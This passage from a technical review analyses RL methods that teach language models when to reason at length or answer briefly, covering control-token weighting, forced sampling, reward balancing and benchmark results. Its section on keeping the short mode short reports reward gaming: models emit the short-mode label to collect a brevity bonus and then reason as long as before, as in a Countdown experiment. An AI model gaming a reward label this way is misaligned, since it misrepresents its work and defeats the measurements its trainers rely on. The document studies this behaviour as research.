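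Long responses also became much shorter. On AIME 2024, the finished model reasoned at length on every problem and averaged 7,099 tokens, against 18,000 to 19,000 after the warm-up. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the reward's preference for short correct answers, but that preference depends on the control token, so two correct long responses receive the same reward whatever their lengths. The training limit of about 24,000 tokens is a likelier cause, because a response that reaches it without an answer receives −1. The length normalisation that DeGRPO keeps for the text is also a likelier cause, because it updates each token of a shorter correct response more strongly than each token of a longer one.

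### When the choice of mode changes too fast

Fang and colleagues also trained with $\alpha=0.5$, which gives the control token a third of the rollout's total weight. Questions that the model always answered correctly in the short mode appeared earlier in training than with $\alpha=0.001$, so the model does learn to choose a mode faster when the weight is larger. They object that the model then sorts questions by the short mode's initial accuracy.

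Suppose the long mode solves a question 75% of the time, while the short mode solves it 30% of the time now and would solve it 80% of the time with practice. With a short premium of 0.5, the long mode currently receives 0.53 more reward on average, but after practice the short mode would receive 0.48 more. If training updates the control token quickly, the short mode's share on this question drops to a few per cent. Most groups of eight then contain no short rollout, so the short mode never gets the practice it needs. If training updates the token slowly, the short mode keeps a fair share of the rollouts while its answers improve.

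The comparison of the two settings tracks how many questions the model answers correctly in the short mode, which shows the difference in speed. It does not measure how many questions the faster run permanently sent to the long mode, or how many extra tokens that used.

### Whether averaging over all tokens would be enough

A simpler change would be to stop dividing by each response's length. DAPO adds up the loss over all tokens and divides by the total number of tokens, so every token, including the control token, has the same weight. Dr. GRPO also weights tokens equally, by dividing by a fixed constant. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) adopts the constant for a vision model that lists the objects in crowded images. Early in training, shorter lists were more likely to have a positive advantage, so GRPO's length normalisation pushed the model towards listing fewer objects.

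Whether token averaging gives control tokens equal weight depends on which token count the trainer divides by. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes dividing by the number of tokens in the whole batch, which gives every control token the same weight. The version of DAPO in *AdaThinking-E* divides by the number of tokens in one group, so control tokens have equal weight within a question but not across questions. With the lengths in the table and an even split between modes, the average response has about 1,400 tokens on GSM8K and 11,300 on AIME. Control tokens for an easy GSM8K question would therefore still count about eight times as much as those for a hard AIME question, compared with nearly nine times under GRPO.

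Token averaging also gives the control token a smaller share of the total weight. In a group with four short responses of 989 tokens each and four long ones of 6,209 each, the eight control tokens together have 0.028% of the weight, compared with 0.059% under GRPO and 0.1% under DeGRPO.

The greater harm is to the training of the text. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that wrong answers tend to be longer, so they can dominate the update under token averaging. Suppose six of eight long responses are correct at 5,000 tokens and two are wrong at 10,000, with rewards of 1 and 0. The advantages are +0.25 and −0.75, which sum to zero over the eight responses, but once they are weighted by length, the negative total is twice the positive total. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) finds neither rule satisfactory, because averaging within each response removes this distortion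 only by giving every response equal weight, however many tokens it contains. If the control token has a separate weight, the trainer can choose the averaging rule for the text without considering its effect on the control token.

### Length-Aware Gradient Regulation

*Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* takes a position between the two averaging rules and adds a boost for the control token. Every token in rollout $i$ gets the weight

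$$w_i=\frac1M\cdot\frac{|o_i|^{-\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{G}|o_j|^{-\beta}}$$

and the control token gets $\lambda w_i$. Here $|o_i|$ is the length of the response, $M$ is a constant that sets the overall scale, and $\beta$ is the length exponent introduced earlier (0 for equal weights, 1 for weights like GRPO's), unrelated to the KL coefficient.

The best balance between accuracy and length came at $\beta=0.4$. The always-short and always-long versions of the paper's 1.5B model average 2,320 and 10,441 tokens on MATH-500. At those lengths, $\beta=0.4$ gives the control token of a short response 1.8 times the weight of a long one's, compared with 4.5 times under GRPO. The boost multiplies both weights, so it doesn't change this ratio.

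With $\lambda=1$, the split between the modes hardly changed during training. A value of 10 let the model learn when to use each mode, while larger values made it use the long mode for questions that the short mode could have learned to solve. This last result agrees with what Fang and colleagues reported for $\alpha=0.5$, using a different model and weighting rule. The two groups also chose similar strengths. At the lengths above, a boost of 10 gives the control token about 0.4% of a short rollout's weight and 0.1% of a long one's.

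The paper attributes the result at $\lambda=1$ to dilution, with thousands of response tokens outweighing the control token. This explanation can't hold in general, because in the Thinkless run the control token had a similarly small share and the policy still collapsed within 120 steps. Perhaps at $\beta=0.4$ the pushes towards the two modes also nearly cancelled.

The same experiments reran Thinkless and AdaptThink from the same warm-up model, which makes the comparison fairer than one based on published scores. These are the results for the 1.5B model, with the change in tokens averaged over MATH-500 and two years of AIME.

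| Method | MATH-500: accuracy, think rate | AIME 2024: accuracy, think rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always long | 80.4%, 100% | 25.7%, 100% | – |
| Thinkless | 78.5%, 28.7% | 24.5%, 97.1% | −32.6% |
| AdaptThink | 81.1%, 30.6% | 25.6%, 95.8% | −38.3% |
| Length-Aware Gradient Regulation, with shaped advantages | 84.6%, 30.2% | 28.1%, 96.3% | −40.6% |

DeGRPO kept both modes here too, from a starting model that Fang and colleagues never used. The three trained models have almost the same think rate, so most of the six-point spread on MATH-500 probably comes from response quality rather than the choice of mode. The difference in quality could come from the length exponent, which changes how strongly the response text is updated, or from the shaped advantages, which protect correct long answers.

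### A reward for the control token alone

*ADaPT* separates the rewards as well as the weights. Each token receives the sum of all rewards that arrive at or after its position. The reward for correctness arrives at the end, so every token receives it, while the mode reward reaches only the token that opens the long mode. With $q_S$ and $q_L$ as the two modes' accuracies among the question's rollouts, that reward is

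$$r_{\text{long}}=w\,(\tau-q_S)+(1-w)\,(q_L-q_S)$$

The first part encourages the long mode when the short mode's accuracy is below a threshold $\tau$, and the second part encourages it when the long mode is more accurate than the short mode. The weight $w$ balances the two.

The control token also receives the correctness reward, so accuracy enters its total twice. On average the long token gets $q_L+r_{\text{long}}$ and the short one gets $q_S$, and these are equal when

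$$q_S=\frac{(2-w)\,q_L+w\tau}{2}$$

With $w=\tau=0.5$, chosen here for illustration, the short mode needs 87.5% accuracy to break even on a question that the long mode always solves. On a question that neither mode can solve, the long mode comes out ahead.

In *ADaPT*, clipping unexpectedly left the choice of mode with almost no gradient. The method forces half of each group into each mode, so it records the control token's old probability as 1/2. With the usual clipping limit of 0.2, a positive advantage stops having any effect once the model gives a mode a probability above 60%, which is 1.2 times 1/2. Clipping affected the control token, which comes first, far more often than the other tokens. For this token only, *ADaPT* therefore uses CISPO, which was developed for the MiniMax-M1 model and caps the probability ratio but still lets the gradient through.

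On Qwen2.5-7B, plain GRPO after the same warm-up averaged 63.3% over seven benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge, at 1,540 tokens per response. It used the long mode for nearly all questions, including easy ones. *ADaPT* averaged 62.7% at 1,031 tokens. Most of the loss was on competition problems in the Olympiad benchmark, where accuracy fell from 39.5% to 35.8%. When forced to reason at length, the *ADaPT* model averaged 63.7%, so training it to choose between modes had not damaged its long mode.

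*AdaThinking-E* replaces the control token's advantage with a reward based on entropy, a measure of how undecided the model is. With two modes, the entropy $H$ is 1 when each has a probability of one half and 0 when the model is certain. For mode $m$ the reward is

$$E_m=w_m\big[(1-s)\,H+s\,(1-H)\big]+p_L+p_S$$

where $p_L$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities of the two control tokens. Their sum discourages the model from opening with anything else. The weight $w_m$ lies between 1 and 2 and is larger for the mode that did better on the question, with adjustments for accuracy tiers and for any strong existing preference. The schedule $s$ rises from near 0 to near 1 during training, so the reward favours indecision first and certainty later. With the best settings, $s$ passes one half at step 800 of 2,000.

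All rollouts for a question have the same $H$, whichever mode they use. If the trainer treats $E_m$ as a fixed number, as it would an ordinary advantage, the average push towards the short mode is $p(1-p)(w_S-w_L)$ times the term in square brackets, where $p$ is the short mode's probability. The accuracies therefore determine which mode the model moves towards, and the entropy affects only how fast it moves. Early in training, the bracketed term shrinks as the model becomes more certain of a mode, which slows a collapse. Later, the term grows as the model becomes more certain, so the model settles more quickly.

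The ablations on Qwen2.5-VL-7B support this interpretation. ChartQA has fairly easy questions about charts, and OCR-Reasoning has harder ones about text in images. Each cell gives accuracy and think rate.

| Entropy reward | ChartQA | OCR-Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (after warm-up) | 87.6%, 9.2% | 21.6%, 10.4% |
| High throughout | 88.1%, 75.6% | 23.7%, 48.4% |
| Low throughout | 87.8%, 0% | 18.7%, 0% |
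| High, then low | 89.1%, 24.3% | 26.5%, 61.9% |

The warm-up model already preferred the short mode, and rewarding certainty from the start made it collapse to using only that mode. Rewarding indecision throughout kept both modes, but the model reasoned more often on the easier benchmark. Moving the midpoint of the schedule from 40% to 60% of training left accuracy about the same and raised the think rates to 39.3% and 83.8%.

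The accuracy tiers and the preference term are rules that people wrote, and without them the think rates were 39.9% and 83.4%. The paper therefore overstates its case when it presents the method as free of human judgements about when to reason.

### Training only the first token

Kim and colleagues go furthest with Root-token Policy Optimization (RPO), which trains only the control token that selects the mode. They can do this because their warm-up has already taught the model to write in both modes. For each question, they force eight rollouts into each mode and use the number of correct answers as the reward for that mode's control token. Training takes fewer than 60 steps on about 1,000 mathematics questions, half easy and half hard.

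The way RPO computes advantages cancels the preference it is meant to give the short mode. Kim and colleagues multiply the short mode's counts by 1.0625 to favour it slightly, then standardise the rewards within each mode over the eight questions in a batch. Multiplying every short-mode reward by the same number also multiplies their mean and standard deviation by that number, so standardising removes the factor.

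Standardising within each mode can also remove the comparison between modes. Suppose a batch has four easy questions, on which both modes get eight out of eight answers right, and four hard ones, on which the short mode gets one right and the long mode gets four. The standardised advantages are +1 for both modes on the easy questions and −1 for both on the hard ones. The update therefore pushes the model towards an even split between modes on easy questions, and further towards whichever mode it already prefers on hard ones. Real batches vary more, so some information about the better mode survives, but the signal may be weak.

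The results differ a good deal between models. Each cell lists the values after the warm-up and after RPO, in that order. Average accuracy is the mean over MATH-500 and two years of AIME.

| Model | Think rate, MATH-500 | Think rate, AIME 2024 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.8% → 31.8% | 72.9% → 93.8% | 50.1% → 51.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.5% → 25.0% | 59.2% → 56.4% | 63.8% → 62.0% |
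| Exaone-4-1.2B | 40.9% → 25.5% | 39.8% → 21.9% | 51.1% → 48.2% |

The smaller Qwen model learned to reason more often on harder problems, as one would hope. Exaone reasoned less on everything, and ended up reasoning slightly less often on AIME than on the much easier MATH-500.

Kim and colleagues estimate that RPO, including its warm-up, uses about 2% of AdaptThink's training compute for an 8B model. Most of the saving comes from training on 1,000 questions instead of AdaptThink's 40,000. By the same accounting, updating every token on the 1,000 questions would raise the total to about 3.5%. Updating only the first token matters more for memory, because the trainer doesn't have to store intermediate results for the whole response. With eight rollouts of 13,000 tokens at once, a 7B model needs an estimated 155 GiB instead of 436 GiB.

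Training only the control token can't improve the answers themselves. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, RPO averages 51.3% over MATH-500 and AIME 2024, compared with AdaptThink's published average of 56.5%. The warm-up had already lowered the average from the original model's 56.3% in long mode to 48.0%. AdaptThink can recover such losses because it also trains the response text. The scores are closer when compute is about equal. A full-response run scored 80.8% on MATH-500 but still reasoned on 90.2% of questions, while one RPO checkpoint scored 80.4% and reasoned on 43.4%.

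The losses outside mathematics are larger. On the programming problems of LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B scored 49.5% when it always reasoned, 30.2% after the warm-up and 35.4% after RPO. When forced into the long mode after RPO, the model still performed almost as well as the original, averaging 53.8% over LiveCodeBench and the science questions of GPQA Diamond, compared with 54.2% for the original. When it chose the mode itself, it averaged 45.4% with a think rate of 61%. Choosing at random at the same rate would give about 46.5%, so whatever the model had learned about hard mathematics problems did not help it recognise hard questions in code and science.

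*AdaCoT* (2025) does the reverse of RPO in some stages of training and gives the control token a weight of zero in the loss. These stages use specialised data, such as mathematics, where long reasoning almost always helps, so training the choice of mode on them could teach the model to reason about everything. The choice can still drift, because training on the text changes the parameters that also produce the control token.

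## Keeping both modes in the training samples

Increasing the weight on the control token doesn't help a mode that the model never samples, because an update acts only on the tokens in the rollouts. Some researchers therefore force a fixed share of the rollouts into each mode. Others let the model sample freely and adjust the rewards to favour whichever mode has become rare.

### AdaptThink's forced split

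Because the distilled DeepSeek models almost never start in the short mode, Zhang and colleagues replace the model's own choice of first token with an even split during training:

$$\pi_{\text{IS}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\begin{cases}0.5 & t=1,\ y_t=\text{closing marker}\\ 0.5 & t=1,\ y_t=w_{\text{start}}\\ \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) & t>1\end{cases}$$

Here $w_{\text{start}}$ is a word that often opens a reasoning trace, such as "Alright". After the first token, the model generates the rest of the response as usual. Each question gets 16 rollouts, eight in each mode.

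These rollouts no longer come from the model's own distribution. The loss corrects for this with an importance ratio, which divides the model's probability of a response by the probability under the sampling distribution:

$$\rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{IS}}(y\mid x)},\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{IS}}}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A\big)\big]$$

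with $\varepsilon=0.2$ and the advantage $A$ from AdaptThink's reward.

Let $p$ be the model's own probability of the closing marker. At the first step on a batch, every later token has the same probability under both distributions, so the ratio for a short response is $p/0.5=2p$. When $p$ is near zero, the ratio shrinks the gradient from each forced short response nearly to zero.

Suppose $p$ is 0.001. A training step uses 128 questions, or 2,048 rollouts, so ordinary sampling would produce about two short responses per step, each at full weight. AdaptThink forces half of the rollouts, 1,024, to be short and gives each a weight of 0.002, for a total weight of about two. Without clipping, the forced samples therefore leave the average gradient unchanged, but they make it far less noisy because it averages over a thousand short answers and every question has examples of both modes. If $p$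 were one in a million, ordinary sampling would produce a short response only about once in 500 steps, which is longer than the whole 314-step run.

Clipping changes the average gradient. When the ratio is below 0.8, responses with a positive advantage still contribute a gradient, but those with a negative advantage do not. So while $p$ is below 0.4, correct short answers raise the probability of the short mode and wrong ones have no effect. For example, if the reference model solves a question 80% of the time, the short mode solves it 50% of the time, and $\delta=0.05$, the average advantage of the short responses is −0.25. Clipping leaves only the correct half, which contributes +0.125. Training therefore favours the short mode at first even though it is much less accurate, which probably helps a rare mode become more common.

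Above $p=0.6$, the same rule stops correct short answers from raising $p$. *ADaPT* corrected this problem for its control token. As written, the loss should not push the short mode's probability far above 60% on any question, yet the trained 7B model used that mode for 99.6% of GSM8K. Training on the response text may have pushed the model further toward the short mode, or the code may treat the first token differently from the formula.

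With the forced samples, the average response on MATH-500 fell below 2,000 tokens. Under ordinary GRPO, which never sampled the short mode, it did not fall below about 3,500. The bonus for short responses can't explain this difference by itself, because it has no effect if the short mode is never sampled.

Zhang and colleagues keep the even split until the end of training so that the model can return to a mode that becomes useful later. Samples of both modes are therefore always available, but the ratio still gives a rare mode little weight.

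### Forcing both modes at full weight

Tencent's R-4B, which was strongly biased toward direct answers after its general training, uses Bi-mode Policy Optimization. For each question, the trainer uses special tokens to force half the rollouts into each mode, then compares all of them in one GRPO group. The reward is a simple check of mathematics answers, with no extra reward for short responses. As GRPO does, the method calculates probability ratios against the model's own earlier probabilities, so a forced response keeps its full weight even if the model was unlikely to choose that mode.

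The single-question calculation from the discussion of collapse shows what this changes. Let $\Delta$ again be the average reward of the short mode minus that of the long mode. With half of the group in each mode, the group mean lies midway between the two averages, so short responses have an average advantage of $\Delta/2$ and long ones $-\Delta/2$. If the loss includes the forced control token and gives every control token equal weight, the push on the logit gap is

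$$\tfrac12(1-p)\tfrac{\Delta}{2}+\tfrac12\,p\,\tfrac{\Delta}{2}=\tfrac{\Delta}{4}$$

Free sampling gives $p(1-p)\Delta$. This equals the forced version at an even split, but at $p=0.02$ the forced version is about 13 times as strong. A rare mode can therefore recover as fast as a common one. The forced update is not the exact gradient of the expected reward, although on a single question it still points towards the better mode.

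R-4B does not need an extra reward for short answers because it already tends to answer directly, so training only has to make it reason more often where reasoning helps. During training, the share of responses that used reasoning rose steeply on reasoning benchmarks and then levelled off, but it rose only slightly on benchmarks such as OCRBench, which tests reading text in images.

On the six benchmarks of visual mathematics and logic, the model's accuracy when it chose its own mode rose from 43.2% to 57.0%, close to the 58.1% it now scored when forced to reason. Accuracy in the short mode also rose, from 42.0% to 49.9%. The model's ability to choose a mode carried over to tasks outside the mathematics used for the reward. On OCRBench it averaged 66 tokens when choosing for itself, against 57 in the short mode and 394 in the long mode, with no loss of accuracy. Under ordinary GRPO, correct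 short responses became more common at first, then dropped and stayed rare.

### Forcing the mode through the prompt

In *Adaptive Deep Reasoning*, another Tencent team (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) forces each mode with an instruction in the prompt, such as a request to answer with a long chain of thought. They report that forcing an opening token instead often makes the answers worse. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on 220,000 long and 220,000 short solutions, some with the instruction and some without, and then trained it with GRPO on 20,000 problems, sampling eight long and eight short rollouts for each.

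An instruction in the prompt creates a difficulty for the choice of mode. The forced samples show which mode works better, but in use the model has to choose without the instruction. Wang and colleagues add a separate loss on the first token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{switch}}=\begin{cases}\max(0,\ P_{\text{long}}-P_{\text{short}}+m_1) & \alpha\ge\theta\\ \max(0,\ P_{\text{short}}-P_{\text{long}}+m_2) & \alpha<\theta\end{cases}$$

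Here $\alpha$ is the accuracy of the eight short rollouts and $\theta$ is a threshold. $P_{\text{long}}$ is the total probability of first tokens that open a reasoning trace, and $P_{\text{short}}$ is the total probability of the most likely other tokens. The loss falls to zero once the preferred mode leads by the margin $m_1$ or $m_2$. In effect, the forced samples label each question as easy or hard, and the loss trains the model to choose its first token according to that label.

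The reward depends on the same threshold. A wrong answer gets −1. If the short rollouts' accuracy $\alpha$ exceeds the threshold $\theta$, the question counts as easy, and a correct short answer gets 1.5 while a correct long one gets 1. Otherwise the question counts as hard, and the two values are swapped. The short mode therefore needs 80% of the long mode's accuracy to match its expected reward on an easy question and 125% on a hard one. When $\alpha$ is close to $\theta$, one more correct short answer can change the reward for every correct response in the group.

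Wang and colleagues say that short responses dominated at the beginning, although their fine-tuned model reasoned at length on 92.9% of their test questions when the prompt contained no instruction. To keep short answers from taking over early, they start with equal rewards for short and long answers and gradually raise the reward for short ones to 1.5. Their printed schedule then drops back to 1, which contradicts their description and is presumably a misprint.

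The final model reasoned at length on 39% of MATH-500 problems and on all AIME 2024 and 2025 problems. On MATH-500 it scored 89.2% with 2,486 tokens, while a model fine-tuned only on long solutions scored 91.2% with 3,631. Two runs without the first-token loss scored 83.8% and 87.6%, and reasoned at length on 22% and 38% of problems, respectively. These two runs differ more from each other than the better one does from the final model, so it is unclear how much the first-token loss contributed.

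### Equal exploration in When2Think

*When2Think* (September 2026) adopts AdaptThink's even split and importance ratio for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. It removes the forced choice after training. The main difference is the reward, in which a correct short answer earns the full efficiency bonus and a correct long answer earns a share of it:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\alpha T}{\tau}\right)$$

where $T$ is the length of the response, $\tau$ is the reference model's average length on that question, and $\alpha$ is 0.9 times the reference model's success rate. For a long response of average length, the share is about 41% on a question that the reference model always solves and 91% on one that it solves a tenth of the time. The preference for the short mode therefore almost disappears on hard questions.

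A comparison model trained without the even split used only the long mode. On GSM-Plus, a set of modified grade-school problems, it solved 86.8% of the questions at least once in three attempts and averaged 1,652 tokens per response. The full method solved 85.7% with 1,052 tokens, so the even split reduced token use by about 36% and accuracy by roughly one point. Both versions used more tokens than the original model, which averaged 590 and solved 79.4%. On AIME 2024, the full method solved 56.0% of the problems with 28% fewer tokens than the original model, which solved 46.0%.

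### AutoThink's penalty for the commoner mode

Tu and colleagues' *Learning When to Think* leaves sampling to the model and changes the rewards. In the first of AutoThink's three stages, the penalty depends on the share $z$ of long responses in the whole batch:

$$d_L=\min\big(1,\max(0,\lambda(z-\gamma))\big),\qquad d_S=\min\big(1,\max(0,\lambda(1-z-\gamma))\big)$$

The target share $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the slope $\lambda$ is 2, so the penalty is zero at an even split and reaches 1 when the whole batch uses one mode. The four reward values become

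| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Long mode | $1-d_L$ | $-d_L$ |
| Short mode | $2(1-d_S)$ | $-1-d_S$ |

For the long mode, this simply subtracts $d_L$ from every reward. When long responses are in the majority, the short mode breaks even at

$$q_S=\frac{1+q_L-d_L}{3}$$

where $q_S$ and $q_L$ are the accuracies of the two modes, as before. At the untrained 1.5B model's accuracies (48.6% long, 37.5% short), the modes earn the same reward when $d_L$ is about 0.36, which corresponds to a batch with 68% long responses. The drift towards the long mode should therefore stop at roughly two-thirds. This is a rough estimate, because it treats all questions alike and both modes improve during training.

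Mean-centring cancels the penalty in a group where every response is long, so AutoThink relies on its ellipsis prompt to produce groups with both modes. On Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, where the ellipsis had little effect at first, short responses became common between steps 100 and 200. By the end of the first stage, average response length had fallen from 9,053 tokens to 3,966, and accuracy from 70.5% to 68.2%.

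When Tu and colleagues left out the balancing and added a length term for correct answers, the 1.5B model collapsed into the short mode instead of the long one. With balancing, the model kept using both modes. But the first stage alone lowered its accuracy to 45.6%, and the gains came in the later stages.

### ARM's bonus for rare formats

Wu and colleagues calculate a format's rarity separately for each question. Their method, Ada-GRPO, multiplies the reward of a correct answer by $G/F$, where $G$ is the number of responses sampled for the question and $F$ is the number of those in the same format. Wrong answers still receive zero. If only one of eight responses uses a given format and it is correct, it receives eight times the usual reward.

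The bonus shrinks during training. At step $t$ of $T$, the formula simplifies to

$$r'=r\left[1+\left(\frac{G}{F}-1\right)\frac{1+\cos(\pi t/T)}{2}\right]$$

so the multiplier starts at $G/F$ and ends at 1.

Such a bonus can lead training to favor a less accurate mode. Suppose a group of eight has six long responses, five of them correct (83%), and two short ones, one of them correct (50%). Without the bonus, if correct responses get a reward of 1 and incorrect ones get 0, the average advantage after dividing by the standard deviation is +0.19 for the long responses and −0.58 for the short ones.

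At the start of training with the bonus, a correct long answer gets a reward of 8/6 = 1.33 and a correct short one gets 8/2 = 4. The group mean is also 1.33, so the five correct long answers have an advantage of zero. The correct short answer has an advantage of +2.31, and each wrong answer has −1.15. The average advantage is now −0.19 for the long mode and +0.58 for the short mode, so training now favors the short mode instead of the long one.

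The decay reverses it again later in training:

| Point in training | Reward for a correct long answer | Reward for a correct short answer | Average, long | Average, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.33 | 4.00 | 1.11 | 2.00 |
| Halfway | 1.17 | 2.50 | 0.97 | 1.25 |
| Three-quarters | 1.05 | 1.44 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| End | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

In this group, the long mode overtakes the short one about 65% of the way through training. Without decay, the two modes would earn the same average reward whenever their shares were proportional to their accuracies. A mode that was right half as often as the other would then keep about a third of the responses indefinitely. When Wu and colleagues trained without decay, test accuracy fluctuated more between checkpoints.

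Their results for single answers, averaged over seven benchmarks, are as follows.

| Model | Ordinary GRPO: accuracy, tokens | Ada-GRPO: accuracy, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 66.5%, 1,136 | 64.4%, 756 |
| 7B | 73.2%, 1,173 | 72.0%, 766 |
| 14B | 77.0%, 1,304 | 75.5%, 853 |

Wu and colleagues report an accuracy loss of less than one point, but this holds only for a majority vote over eight answers. For single answers, the loss is 1.2 to 2.1 points. On CommonsenseQA the 7B model gained three points and used 136 tokens instead of 491, but on MATH it lost 5.5 points. When forced into the long format, it averaged 74.5%, slightly better than the GRPO model, so the loss comes from its choice of format and not from weaker long reasoning. Training also took about half as long, because shorter rollouts are faster to generate.

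By the end of training, the reward is the same as in the ordinary GRPO run that collapsed within about ten steps, yet the finished models still use the short formats. They may have learned which questions need long reasoning, or training may stop before the weaker bonus lets the long format take over. Training for a few hundred more steps after the bonus has gone would distinguish between these explanations.

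### Switch-Reasoner's two levels

Switch-Reasoner (Fang and colleagues, July 2026) presents long reasoning as a tool call and combines control over the whole batch with a reward for each question. A different group developed Thinkless.

After each batch, a controller records the share and the accuracy of each mode. It then decides whether to multiply one mode's rewards in the next batch by a factor below 1:

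- If short answers are more accurate by over two points but make up less than 20% of responses, it penalises the long mode.
- If long answers are more accurate by over two points but short ones make up more than 80%, it penalises the short mode.
- If either mode exceeds 98% of responses, it penalises that mode whatever the accuracies.

This lets the mix of modes vary over a wide range, whereas AutoThink pulls the batch towards an even split. But comparing the two modes' accuracies can be misleading. If the model already uses the short mode mainly for easy questions, short answers will look more accurate even when long reasoning would have done better on the same questions.

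The question-level part avoids this by forcing four extra responses in each mode on every question. A question counts as "must-think" if the long mode's success rate is at least 50 percentage points higher than the short mode's. It counts as "safe-direct" if the short mode succeeds at least three times out of four and the long mode succeeds less often. Choosing the matching mode raises the reward by 0.03, and choosing the other mode lowers it by 0.03. All other questions count as uncertain, and the choice of mode doesn't change their reward.

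A question that both modes solve four times out of four is therefore labeled uncertain, so this reward does not encourage the model to skip reasoning on the easiest questions. Chance still produces some preference for the short mode. If both modes are right 75% of the time and each is sampled four times, the question will be labeled safe-direct in about 33% of cases and must-think in about 11%.

Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models on 11 tasks that involve images.

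| Training | 4B: score, think rate | 8B: score, think rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always long | 70.7, 100% | 71.9, 100% |
| Always short | 65.0, 0% | 65.8, 0% |
| Batch controller only | 70.8, 85.7% | 72.0, 30.3% |
| Both levels | 71.6, 51.5% | 72.2, 37.7% |

The controller kept both modes in use, but the two models ended with very different think rates. Adding the question-level reward brought the rates closer together, lowering one and raising the other. The scores changed by less than a point.

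Fang and colleagues conclude that the method is fairly stable when they change the number of forced samples or the reward weights, though the scores are more stable than the think rates. With two forced samples per mode instead of four, the 4B model scored 70.4 and its think rate rose to 72.1%. Lowering the must-think margin from 50 points to 25 gave a score of 70.8 and a think rate of 80.6%. Loosening the safe-direct rule to accept ties saved much more reasoning but lowered the score.

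### Hand-set values and runs without balancing

All of these methods need some values that a person has to choose, but the number varies widely.

| Method | Main values set by hand | Result without the balancing |
|---|---|---|
| AdaptThink | Even split, opening word for long responses, short bonus | Never found the short mode |
| R-4B | Even split | Correct short responses became rare |
| Adaptive Deep Reasoning | Even split, accuracy threshold, reward values, warm-up length, two margins, weight of the first-token loss | Not tested |
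| When2Think | Even split, size and scaling of the efficiency bonus | Long mode only |
| AutoThink | Target share, slope, four reward values, length of each stage | Collapse into the long mode |
| ARM | Shape and length of the decay | Collapse into the long format |
| Switch-Reasoner | Five controller thresholds, penalty factor, number of forced samples, three thresholds and two weights for the question-level reward | Not tested for the controller |

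Forced sampling needs the fewest settings and works even when the starting model has only one mode. But it requires generating long responses to easy questions throughout training, while a rarity bonus lets rollouts become shorter as the model learns. ARM's bonus doesn't require a target share, but like AutoThink's penalty, it needs a model that already samples both modes.

Most of the tests in the table omitted the balancing from the start. AutoThink provides the main evidence about removing it later. Its second stage uses the plain reward that had quickly driven the 1.5B model into the long mode, but the mix of modes fluctuated over 440 steps without collapsing. Tu and colleagues attribute this to the stability established in the first stage.

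The break-even rule suggests a more specific reason. After all three stages, the 1.5B model averaged 52.1% with its standard prompt. When forced to skip thinking, it averaged 50.9%, up from 37.5% before training. With the standard prompt at 52.1%, the short mode needs about 50.7% to break even, so the plain reward no longer favours the long mode on average. However, forced short-mode responses averaged 4,722 tokens, almost as many as the 5,408 with the standard prompt, so much of the short mode's improvement may come from reasoning that had moved into the answer.

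## Making sure the short mode stays short

A short-mode label saves nothing if the model reasons at length after it. In most of these methods, the reward depends on the control token, which a program can read easily. A model can therefore earn the short premium by opening with the short-mode token and then reasoning much as it would in the long mode. AutoThink's 1.5B model may have done this to some extent.

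### The failed Countdown experiment

Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet use three modes in *Learning When to Think*, but they first tried two, Short and Long, and report a clear failure of this kind in an appendix. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to choose between the two modes on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. A correct Long answer received a fixed reward. The reward for a correct Short answer started higher but fell with every token, so beyond a certain length it was lower than the reward for a Long answer.

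Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both of the game's difficulty levels, but responses labelled Short averaged about 1,000 tokens, the same as those labelled Long, even when Short had become the dominant mode. In every configuration, the model collapsed into one mode within 30 to 50 steps. Intermediate premiums and a stronger push towards an even split between the modes did not prevent this.

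The labels were only part of the problem. Hardly any question needed the Long mode, because extra tokens did not help the model solve the questions it got wrong. When Kassenaar and colleagues forced the modes apart with a hard limit on length, accuracy at each level stayed nearly identical. Always choosing Short would be correct on such a task if the mode were actually brief, but the collapse into Short was a failure because it saved no tokens.

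### Three modes with hard caps

Kassenaar and colleagues then moved to the MATH competition problems, which vary much more in difficulty, and changed the method. They asked the model to begin each response with NoThink, Short or Long. During training, a NoThink response has to reach its final answer within 1,024 tokens of the control token, and a Short response within 3,000. A response that exceeds its cap counts as wrong even if its answer is correct. Long responses have only the general training limit of about 16,000 tokens. The caps make the two brief modes fail on problems that need more working, so training still favors using Long for them.

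With $L$ as the number of tokens after the control token, the rewards are

$$r=\begin{cases}1.3\times0.99984^{L} & \text{correct, NoThink}\\ 1.2\times0.99994^{L} & \text{correct, Short}\\ 1 & \text{correct, Long}\\ 0 & \text{wrong}\\ -0.5 & \text{no mode given}\end{cases}$$

For correct responses of equal length, NoThink pays best up to about 800 tokens, Short from there to about 3,000, and Long beyond that. The first crossing is where the NoThink and Short rewards are equal:

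$$L=\frac{\ln(1.3/1.2)}{\ln 0.99994-\ln 0.99984}\approx\frac{0.0800}{0.0001}=800$$

The paper's general formula for the discounts would put this crossing at the NoThink cap of 1,024 tokens, which requires a discount of about 0.99986. The reported discount of 0.99984 instead matches the stated crossing at 800 tokens. The discrepancy has little effect, since at 1,024 tokens a correct NoThink answer earns 1.10 and a correct Short answer earns 1.13.

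In practice the modes produce responses of different lengths, so the break-even accuracy is more informative than the crossings. A correct NoThink answer of 336 tokens earns 1.23 and a wrong answer earns nothing, so NoThink needs only 81% of Long's accuracy to match its average reward. A correct Short answer of 1,000 tokens earns 1.13, so Short breaks even at 89% of Long's accuracy. On easy questions, the model can therefore lose considerable accuracy by answering briefly and still earn the same average reward.

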